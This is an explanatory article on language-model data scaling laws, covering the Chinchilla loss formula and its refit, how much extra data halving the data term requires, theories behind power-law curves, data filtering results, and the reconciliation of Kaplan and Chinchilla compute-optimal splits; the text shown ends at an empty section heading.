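# Data scaling laws and how much more training data each generation of AI models needs

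## Four meanings of "disproportionately more data"

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, and more text, other things equal, gives a better model. Data scaling laws are formulas, fitted by researchers, that predict how much error will remain in a model trained on a given amount of text. They work well enough that developers use small, cheap training runs to forecast the results of expensive ones. According to these formulas, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data.

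That shape is behind a common worry about AI progress, that every new generation of models needs disproportionately more data than the last. The claim is neither true nor false until we specify what the data is disproportionate to, and people who argue about it often have different comparisons in mind.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Text is measured in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. The ratio varies between models because developers split text differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports that Llama 3's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) averages 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. A trillion Llama 3 tokens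 therefore holds about a quarter more English than a trillion Llama 2 tokens, so raw token counts understate how much the text grew between the two models.

The model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of connections between simple processing nodes arranged in layers. When the model makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts those strengths to improve its performance. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters.

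Loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The loss is the average of these errors over text the model has not seen. It never reaches zero, because real text is not fully predictable.

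Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a shortcut for it. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much work as the prediction did, another 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for D tokens:

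C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports.

D in that formula counts tokens processed, and a training run can process the same text many times. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, and the distinct text in it is the number of unique tokens, U. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes trained on the same 250 million unique tokens with the same compute budget. One had 280 million parameters and made 12 passes over the pool, processing 3 billion tokens. Another had 700 million parameters and made 5 passes, processing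 1.25 billion. The smaller model processed 2.4 times as many tokens but saw exactly the same text, so it used more data only if repeated tokens count.

All of this describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Because the model writes the attempts itself, developers mainly need tasks with a dependable way of scoring them, known as reinforcement-learning environments, rather than human text.

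For years, people counting training data could ignore post-training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that began to change around September 2024, when researchers found ways to get useful gains from more post-training. A count of pretraining tokens now leaves out a good part of what goes into a new model.

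### Quantity, quality and coverage

Even within pretraining, "more data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), crediting the breakdown to Herbie Bradley. More quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as further articles like those on Wikipedia. Higher quality means better demonstrations of skills the dataset already teaches, such as expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to difficult maths problems. Wider coverage means adding knowledge the dataset lacks altogether. Davidson's example is how to operate the machines in a factory, which ten more Wikipedias would do little to teach.

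Scaling laws are mostly about quantity. Researchers fit each one to training runs on the same sort of text, and D counts every token alike, whether it comes from a textbook or a comment thread. But developers keep changing the text. For Llama 3, Meta used a classifier to cut back subjects that the web has too much of, such as arts and entertainment. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. When two models differ in their mix as well as their token counts, the ratio of those counts describes only part of the change.

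### What a generation is

A generation usually means a new flagship model with a new number, but the number is a poor guide to how much compute went into training the model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT, but that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that newer post-training methods improved performance at a lower cost. In its illustrative figures, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, while the new methods could reach the same overall performance with about $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. These are outside estimates and cover only the final training run. Including experiments, Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

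Compute also grows unevenly between Meta's numbered Llama generations. In Epoch AI's table of open models, the largest Llama 2 model used about 1.5 times as much compute as the largest Llama 1 model, while the largest Llama 3 model used almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model.

It is also unclear from outside whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, returned to the old hundredfold step in training compute. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the number of chips behind its training at 100,000, but calculating compute also requires knowing how long the chips ran and how hard they worked. The definition of training compute is unsettled too. Epoch raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it.

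For simplicity, the worked examples ignore model names and define one generation as a hundredfold increase in training compute, OpenAI's old step. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, a hundredfold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, and one every three years would require about fivefold annual growth. Because C ≈ 6ND, the multiples for model size (N) and training tokens (D) must have a product of 100, such as 10 × 10 or 2 × 50.

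### Four comparisons for one pair of models

Take two invented models one generation apart. The loss figures and the stock of text are made up as well.

| | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100× |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 50 billion | 5× |
| Tokens processed, all unique | 200 billion | 4 trillion | 20× |
| Loss | 2.1 | 1.9 | down by about a tenth |
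| Usable text in existence (tokens) | 10 trillion | 12 trillion | 1.2× |

Did Model B need disproportionately more data?

Data did not grow disproportionately relative to compute. It grew 20 times while compute grew 100 times, so each token used five times as much compute as before. This follows partly from the formula, because the number of tokens processed can outgrow compute only if the model shrinks. As long as models keep growing, data will lag behind compute, and the open question is by how much. Researchers usually express the lag as a power of compute. Here 20 is about 100 to the power 0.65, and a power of 1 would mean that the two grew at the same rate.

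Data grew disproportionately relative to model size. Parameters grew fivefold and data twentyfold, which raised the ratio of tokens to parameters from 20 to 80. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Later studies have found different ratios.

The comparison also depends on which parameters one counts. In sparse models, only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from December 2024, had about 22 training tokens per parameter, by Epoch AI's count, but 400 per active parameter. Someone comparing it with an older model whose parameters are all active could correctly report either almost no change in the ratio or a very large one.

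Model B's increase in data looks most disproportionate when compared with the improvement, since it used twenty times the text for a 10% lower loss. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token rose from about 12% to about 15%. Model B is also five times larger, so the extra text did not produce the whole gain. Loss is also only one measure of improvement. When Meta's researchers forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores, they used an S-shaped curve to link a model's accuracy on a test to its loss on the correct answers. On such a curve, the same small drop in loss may barely change a score near either end but change it a great deal in the middle.

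Finally, data use can grow disproportionately to supply. It grew twentyfold while the stock of usable text grew by a fifth. There is no shortage yet, since Model B used 4 trillion of the 12 trillion tokens available. But if data use grew twentyfold again, the next generation would need 80 trillion tokens, and there would be a shortage.

The answer can depend on whether data is repeated. Suppose Model B had reached its 4 trillion tokens by making four passes over 1 trillion unique ones. Compute and model size would be the same, but unique text would have grown only fivefold. It would still have grown faster than the supply, but at the same rate as model size instead of four times faster.

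These comparisons are easy to confuse. Lovelace and colleagues, for instance, open their paper by observing that training compute is outpacing the availability of high-quality data, which is a different comparison again, between compute and supply. Between Models A and B, compute outgrew the stock of text by a factor of about 83. Data use outgrew the stock by a factor of about 17, because much of the new compute went into making the model bigger.

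## How loss falls as training data grows

Model B's lower loss came partly from its extra text and partly from its extra parameters. Researchers usually separate the two effects with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same researchers trained to test their results. L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

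E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if a model captured every regularity in the language. The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all those regularities. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at the sum by comparing the ideal predictor with the best network that N parameters allow and with the network that one pass over D tokens actually produces. The size term is the gap in loss between the ideal predictor and the best network, and the data term is the gap between the best network and the trained one. The loss equals E plus these two gaps by definition. The assumptions are that the data gap depends only on D and that each gap follows a power law, so multiplying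 N or D by a given factor always shrinks its term by the same proportion.

### The constants and their correction

To estimate the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 usable runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their constants came out differently:

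| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The first fit had two problems. The first was rounding: the data exponent was 0.2849 but was printed as 0.28, and because D is so large, this inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The second was a fault in the fitting. The program searches for the constants that give the smallest total error across all the runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the search stopped before it reached the best answer. As a result, the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required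 about 600,000 training runs. A lead author on the original paper has since confirmed the fitting fault.

The large standard error on B is less serious than it looks, because B is the value of the data term for a model trained on a single token, far fewer than in any run in the sample. Within the range of those runs, a higher B and a higher β largely cancel out.

The correction raises β, so the data term falls faster as data grows, but it also raises E, so there is less loss left to remove. At a trillion tokens, the data term, which is the most that extra data could still take off the loss, is 0.157 with the original constants (unrounded) and 0.085 with the refitted ones.

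With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.13 for Model A and 1.96 for Model B, close to the invented figures of 2.1 and 1.9. About 0.10 of the 0.17 drop comes from the extra text and 0.07 from the extra parameters.

These constants are specific to one tokenizer, one mixture of text and one way of training. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The form of the equation is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares the three-term formula with a rival in which model size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' formula, instead of contributing separate terms. On one set of runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the rival made less than half the error when predicting runs with more data than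 the fit had included. The two did about equally well on the most distant predictions, so the three-term formula remains a reasonable but imprecise guide.

### What it costs to halve the data term

If the amount of data is multiplied by k, the data term becomes B/(kD)^β, which is k^(−β) times what it was. Halving it requires k^(−β) = ½, so:

k = 2^(1/β)

Halving the data term of the loss takes about 12 times as much data if β is 0.28. With the refitted value of 0.366, it takes about 6.6 times as much, or between 6 and 7.4 times if β is off by one standard error. The multiple doesn't depend on B or D, so it is the same whether a developer starts from a billion tokens or a trillion.

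Hoffmann and colleagues cite a classical result that the data term cannot shrink faster than 1/D^½ under this kind of training. At that limit, halving the term would take four times as much data. They thought future models and training methods should aim to raise the exponents.

Each time the training data grows by the same factor, loss falls by a smaller amount. The following table uses the refitted constants and assumes a model so large that its size term is negligible. The last three rows extrapolate beyond the runs used for the fit, which had at most 500 billion tokens.

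| Training tokens | Data term | Fall from the row above | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.064 | | 2.88 |
| 10 billion | 0.458 | 0.606 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 0.261 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 0.112 | 1.90 |
| 10 trillion | 0.037 | 0.048 | 1.85 |
| 100 trillion | 0.016 | 0.021 | 1.83 |

Every tenfold increase in training data cuts the data term of the loss by 57%. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.048. The next tenfold increase, to 100 trillion, lowers it by only 0.021 and requires 90 trillion additional tokens rather than 9 trillion.

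Each equal proportional cut in the data term requires multiplying the data by the same factor, but equal absolute cuts require a larger factor each time. Suppose a developer with 1 trillion tokens wants to lower the loss by 0.02 repeatedly, using data alone. It must multiply its data by about 2.1 for the first cut, 2.7 for the second, 5 for the third and 81 for the fourth, which brings the total to around 2,300 trillion tokens. A fifth cut is impossible, because less than 0.02 of the data term remains.

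### Why Kaplan's exponent looks so much smaller

Kaplan and colleagues, in 2020, had reported a data exponent of only 0.095. Read in the same way as β, it would mean that a halving takes nearly 1,500 times the data. But the two exponents describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss to a single power law with no irreducible part:

L = (D_c/D)^0.095

where D_c is a constant. Their exponent therefore describes how fast the total falls, including the part that no amount of data can remove, while β describes only the part that data can remove.

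The table above shows how far apart the two exponents can be on a single curve. Between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, the total loss falls from 2.88 to 2.28. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two points gives an exponent of about 0.10, even though β is 0.366 throughout. That is very close to the figure from Kaplan and colleagues, whose datasets covered much the same range, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The same fit between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens gives about 0.011, because nearly all of the loss there is irreducible.

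Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must have a floor, but they left it out of their power law because they saw no sign that their models were getting near it. The power law was a reasonable description of their data, but it extrapolates poorly because, without a floor, it predicts that the loss will keep falling toward zero.

### Why the curve is a power law

One family of theories tries to explain the curve by the dimension of the data. These theories treat every passage of text as a point in an abstract space, where each direction is some feature that matters for predicting what comes next. A model's predictions for points between its training examples get worse as the nearest example gets further away. If the points lie along a line, halving the distance between neighbours takes twice as many examples. On a surface it takes four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many.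 If the error is proportional to the distance, the data exponent is 1/d. If the function being learned is smooth, the error falls faster than the distance does, but the exponent still shrinks as d grows.

Sharma and Kaplan tied error to the dimension of the data in this way in 2020, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). A later theory by Bahri and colleagues, summarised in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025), distinguishes two regimes. In the resolution-limited regime, error arises because the examples are too far apart, as described above. In the variance-limited regime, the examples are close enough together, and the remaining error comes from the random noise of a finite sample. Kaplan and colleagues had argued that such noise should fall as 1/D, an exponent of 1. Researchers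 measure exponents far below 1 for language, which suggests that language models are still limited by resolution.

These theories generally assume that training examples are spread evenly over the space. Language is nothing like that, because a few patterns turn up constantly and most are rare. The main alternative builds on this unevenness. Suppose that language is made up of a huge number of separate patterns, that a model learns each one after meeting it a certain number of times, and that the k-th most common pattern turns up with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). Then:

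- D tokens are enough to learn the patterns down to a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+a)).
- The remaining error is the combined frequency of all the rarer patterns, which is proportional to that rank to the power −a.
- The error therefore falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

If a is 1, a model trained on a hundred times as much data learns ten times as many patterns and has a tenth of the error, so the exponent is ½. The refitted exponent of 0.366 would require an a of about 0.58. In this account, each new pattern is no harder to learn than the last, but it is rarer, so the model needs more text to find it and gains less from learning it.

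Cagnetta and colleagues trace versions of the idea to Hutter (2021), who derived exponents for a learner that memorises a table, and to Michaud and colleagues (2023), who proposed that models learn discrete "quanta" of knowledge whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects Zipf's law to scaling through two other regularities, one in how vocabulary grows with the length of a text and one in how much information longer stretches of text contain. Cagnetta and colleagues consider this construction highly stylised and doubt that it captures the long-range connections in real language.

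Neither family can predict an exponent in advance, because nobody knows the dimension of language or the true frequency of its patterns well enough. Researchers can usually find a value of d or a that fits afterwards. Cagnetta and colleagues try to do better with a theory that uses only quantities that can be measured in the text.

One explanation is that more data lets a model use words further back. The correlation between two tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−c). In a sample of P tokens, a model can only detect correlations stronger than the sampling noise, which is proportional to 1/√P. Setting the two equal gives the furthest distance the model can use, which grows as P^(1/(2c)). When the model uses the n preceding tokens, its remaining uncertainty about the next one falls as n^(−g), so the reducible loss should fall as P^(−g/(2c)).

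They then measured g and c in two collections of text. For TinyStories, which contains simple stories written by OpenAI's models, g was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, g was 0.265 and c was 0.94, which predicts 0.141. As the training data grew, the models' losses fell at rates compatible with these predictions, over most of the range for TinyStories and all of it for Wikipedia. The researchers fitted these power laws without subtracting a floor, so the exponents should be compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 rather than with β.

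This is the strongest result of its kind so far, because the prediction had no adjustable constants. But the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, or about two sentences. It is unknown whether the same mechanism governs a model trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

There is also evidence that scaling laws don't require power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained models to predict random walks, which are sequences made by stepping at random between connected points in a network. The loss followed scaling laws even when they built the network so that the data had no power-law structure. When they replaced real language with text from progressively simpler models, the exponents shifted steadily. So the exponent depends on what the model is learning, but the uneven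 frequencies of words cannot be the only source of the curve. These uneven frequencies may also explain more than the data term. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derived a scaling law for model width from Zipf's law alone, in a toy model that predicts each word from the one before.

### Whether better data changes the exponent

If most new text improves a model little because it repeats patterns the model has already learned, a developer could try to select the text that improves it most. How much this helps in the long run depends on whether it changes B or β. If careful selection made every token worth three ordinary ones but left β unchanged, the data term would be a third lower at every scale, but halving it again would still take 6.6 times as much data. Only a higher β would reduce that multiple.

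*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that a higher exponent, or an even faster fall in error, is possible in theory. It analysed a very simple neural network that sorts examples into two classes, assuming that the examples could be ranked by difficulty and the easy ones thrown away. Keeping a fixed share, such as the hardest fifth, makes the error drop quickly at first, but it then returns to the same power law as before. If the share kept shrinks as the pool of examples grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. Experiments with image-recognition networks also beat the power law.

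Keeping a smaller share of a larger pool still requires collecting the larger pool. The method saves compute, since the model trains on less, but it does not solve a shortage of text. It also needs a very good way of ranking examples. Sorscher and colleagues tried ten ways of ranking images on ImageNet, a large standard collection, and most did badly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is the range where pruning was supposed to beat the power law.

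For language, the evidence mostly points to data quality changing the constant rather than the exponent. Subramanyam and colleagues added a quality score, Q, to the three-term formula, so that the data term becomes B/(D^β Q^γ), where γ sets how much quality matters. They added noise to training text at seven levels and found that the formula predicted the loss well. Because the formula keeps β the same at every level of quality, the good fit is consistent with a fixed exponent but doesn't directly test for one. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that moderate noise in machine translation data mostly shifted the curve and left the exponent unchanged.

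Even a shift in the constant may not last as models grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a large web dataset, ranked by similarity to the tests used to judge the models. The strictest filter gave the best results at small compute budgets, but looser filters overtook it one by one as compute grew. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. The full sample was among the worst choices for small models, but it beat all five filtered versions for models of 330 million parameters or more, given enough passes over the data. Large models even gained from extra documents with the words in random order, presumably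 because "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

The filtered versions were smaller, so the models had to repeat them more often, which explains part of the result. But a developer who has run out of new text would face the same choice between repeating a smaller filtered dataset more often and repeating a larger unfiltered one less often. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, no filtering could beat a standard filter once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ operations, or about 26,000 times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. They extrapolated this threshold from pools of 10 billion tokens or fewer, so it is very uncertain.

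Sorscher and colleagues recommend selecting more strictly as data grows. This is compatible with Mohri and colleagues' results because Sorscher and colleagues assume there is always more data to choose from, while Mohri and colleagues use a fixed pool and do not replace what the filter removes. None of these experiments shows selection raising the data exponent of a language model.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

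On the refitted curve, going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a very large model from 1.90 to 1.85. Loss is a logarithm, so small differences in it compound over a passage. A fall of 0.048 per token raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct token by about 5% on average. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability that it assigns to the real text rises more than 120-fold.

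A small drop in loss can greatly improve performance on a task that requires many correct steps. Suppose that an answer is 100 tokens long and that any wrong token makes it incorrect. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right 13% of the time. At 99% per token, it will succeed 37% of the time. The loss on those tokens has fallen by only 0.01, but the success rate has nearly tripled. Loss is also an average over all kinds of tokens, so a model could become much better at arithmetic without changing the average much, because so little of the text is arithmetic.

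Hoffmann and colleagues compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while the earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's loss was lower on all 19 collections of text in a standard test set, but on 15 of them by only about 3% to 6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

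When the training text stays the same, models with lower loss tend to be more capable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that this holds across different model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models that differed in size and in how they stretched a limited supply of data, and found that their average results on a group of tests still fell on one curve when plotted against loss.

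Results vary a lot between individual tasks, though, which averages can obscure. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that performance on individual tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how, as loss falls, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

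On hard tasks, a model's scores may barely improve for a long time as its loss falls. Small and medium models in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* scored close to chance on tests such as school maths problems and programming exercises, so the researchers instead measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers. That measure kept improving with the overall loss while the scores barely moved. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that performance on a task can be difficult to measure until the loss falls below a certain threshold. A model just above such a threshold could go from failing nearly every problem to solving a fair number of them if its loss fell by a few hundredths.

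## How much data a compute-optimal model needs

Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the number of training tokens must halve the size of the model. Loss is higher than it needs to be if the model is too large to train on enough text within the budget, or too small to learn everything it could from the text. A compute-optimal model has the split between size and tokens that gives the lowest loss for its budget. How fast the token count in that split grows with compute determines how much more data each generation needs, at least if developers only care about loss.

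### Deriving the split

Suppose that a developer makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, which leaves compute unchanged. The size term of the loss, A/N^α, falls by about α percent of its value, and the data term, B/D^β, rises by about β percent of its value. The change is worth making as long as the fall is bigger than the rise. At the best split, the two are equal:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

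Since α and β are constants, the size term and the data term must keep the same ratio to each other as compute grows. That requires N^α to grow in proportion to D^β, so N grows as D^(β/α). Substituting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C ∝ D^(1 + β/α), and therefore:

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)) and N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The optimal number of tokens grows more slowly with compute when the data exponent, β, is higher. This is because the data term falls faster as tokens are added, so it takes fewer extra tokens to keep it in balance with the size term. If α and β are equal, tokens and parameters both grow as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as many of each.

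Training tokens should grow as C^0.54 under the original Chinchilla constants and as C^0.49 under the refitted ones. With the refitted constants, the hypothetical Model A from the first section is almost exactly compute-optimal. The best split of its compute budget is 9.9 billion parameters and 201 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Two incompatible answers

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the optimal number of tokens grows only as C^0.27, while model size grows as C^0.73, so a tenfold increase in compute requires less than twice as much data. They found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which made it most efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Developers acted on this conclusion, and by early 2022 most of the largest models had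 been trained on about 300 billion tokens each, even though some were much bigger than others.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this result conflicted with another of their own. Their experiments on overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training text instead of general patterns, implied that data should grow as C^0.54. If data grew at only half that exponent, their formula for compute would eventually predict a loss below the minimum given by their formula for data. They estimated that this would happen at a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their scaling laws to fail by that point.

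Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and tokens. The winners' token counts grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one. When they plotted loss against model size, each budget produced a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that were too large on the other. The token counts at the bottoms of the valleys grew as C^0.51.
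- They fitted the three-term formula to the final losses and derived the split from its constants, which gave C^0.54.

The third method's estimate differed from the other two, but Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected its constants, which lowered the estimate to 0.49, in line with the others. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the second method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

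When parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, the number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant, at about 20 in these experiments. By the first method's projections, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion training tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion.

DeepMind tested this prediction with Chinchilla. The three methods had put the optimal size for Gopher's compute between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, whereas Gopher had 280 billion. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, yet it had a lower loss, scored higher on exams, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tests. The refitted formula also predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, because the smaller model adds about 0.03 to the size term while the extra training text takes about 0.06 off the data term.

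The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget, but weak evidence about the exponent, because it involves only two models trained with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had no other runs at that scale. The two models also differed slightly in their tokenizers, their mix of text and the algorithm that adjusted their parameters. And because Chinchilla was trained on so much more text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, so the researchers put more weight on exams and other tasks than on loss. The evidence for an exponent near 0.5 comes mainly from the hundreds of smaller runs. At the highest compute budgets in that group, the optimal model size had begun to fall below the fitted line. If that trend continued, data should grow somewhat faster than the square root of compute.

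### Why Kaplan's estimate was too low

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups counted parameters. Language models have an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers that the rest of the network can use. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their count because this made the trends cleaner. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but embeddings can be most of the total in a small one, and their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

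Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out the effect of leaving out embedding parameters. By their approximation, embeddings roughly double the size of a model with 10 million other parameters but add only 1% to one with 10 billion. Between these two models, the count without embeddings grows a thousandfold, while the full count grows only about 500-fold. Someone using the count without embeddings will therefore overestimate how much of the extra compute should go to model size.

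They then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs for models in Kaplan's size range, leaving out the embeddings. The optimal model size appeared to grow as C^0.78 with the refitted constants and C^0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models. In the same runs, the optimal number of tokens grew as C^0.51 when they counted every parameter and as C^0.26 when they left out the embeddings.

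Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead reproduced Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two datasets. These are their results on one of them, a large collection of web pages:

| Set-up | Tokens grow as | Optimal tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
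| Reproduction of Kaplan's | C^0.17 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | C^0.29 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | C^0.40 | 7 to 50 |
| Tuned settings for each model size | C^0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first exponent is lower than the published 0.27 because Kaplan and colleagues partly corrected their figure for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters. Their uncorrected figure was 0.12.

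The last layer of the network scores every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is an early stage of training in which adjustments to the parameters start tiny and gradually grow. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire optimal run for some small models. Those models had to process extra text to finish it, so small compute budgets appeared to need a lot of data, and the amount needed appeared to grow slowly as budgets increased. Finally, small models processed about half a million tokens between adjustments, so their parameters were adjusted only a few hundred times.

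Developers usually shrink the adjustments again towards the end of training. Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed Kaplan's error on the timing of this step, which Kaplan and colleagues had set for runs far longer than the ones they were comparing. But when Porian and colleagues fixed the timing, the exponent only moved from 0.40 to 0.43, and the runs in the final row of the table don't shrink the adjustments at all. The timing affects how low the loss gets, but it has little effect on the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to extrapolating from runs that stopped before their loss had levelled off. That can't be the whole explanation either, since Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 from runs that also stopped early.

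The two reconciliations weigh the causes differently. Pearce and Song think that how parameters were counted, combined with the small scale, explains most of the gap, while Porian and colleagues needed two more corrections to close it. Pearce and Song's own training runs used models with fewer than 5 million parameters, where embeddings matter most, so I would not read much into how fully the counting explained those results. Both groups agree that the problems fade as models grow, and both ended up with Hoffmann's exponent. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio, but they checked for this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

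### What one generation requires

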